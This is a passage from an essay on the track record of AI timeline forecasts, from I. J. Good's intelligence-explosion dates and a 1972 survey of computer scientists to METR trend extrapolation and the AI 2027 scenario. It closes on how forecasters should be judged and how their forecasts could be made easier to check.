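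Muehlhauser collects several forecasts by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an "explosion". In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good had the idea of the research loop long before anyone could measure it, but his dates were too early.

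Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the optimism of the period. Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he also predicted that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. A magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many obvious errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The 42% turned out to be right, at least on a demanding definition of human-level intelligence.

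This history is less useful as a track record than it might appear. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial expert systems. About 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The errors in these forecasts are therefore far from independent. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but he isn't confident of it.

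The early forecasters also had no series of measurements like METR's. Kokotajlo's group can extrapolate a trend that has held for several years, which is better than guessing from a few chess games. But the group still makes the assumption that Muehlhauser found in the chess researchers, because its forecast requires the trend to hold outside the tasks on which METR measured it.

Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. In the original AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo's group projected that AI could complete months-long tasks by late 2026, more than a hundred times the length Naam finds in real research. But Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Forecasters can thus be too optimistic about real tasks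 and too pessimistic about benchmarks in the same year, as one would expect if performance on the two is less closely linked than they assume.

A single missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it as one possibility among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, warns against dismissing everyone who took 2027 seriously if nothing dramatic happens that year, though he accepts that they should lose some credibility. Someone who gave a 40% chance should lose much less than someone who gave 90%. Forecasts would be easier to check if forecasters published separate doubling times for software and for another field, such as legal work. Within a year or two, measurements would begin to show whether the other field was keeping pace with software, long before anyone could judge a forecast about AGI.
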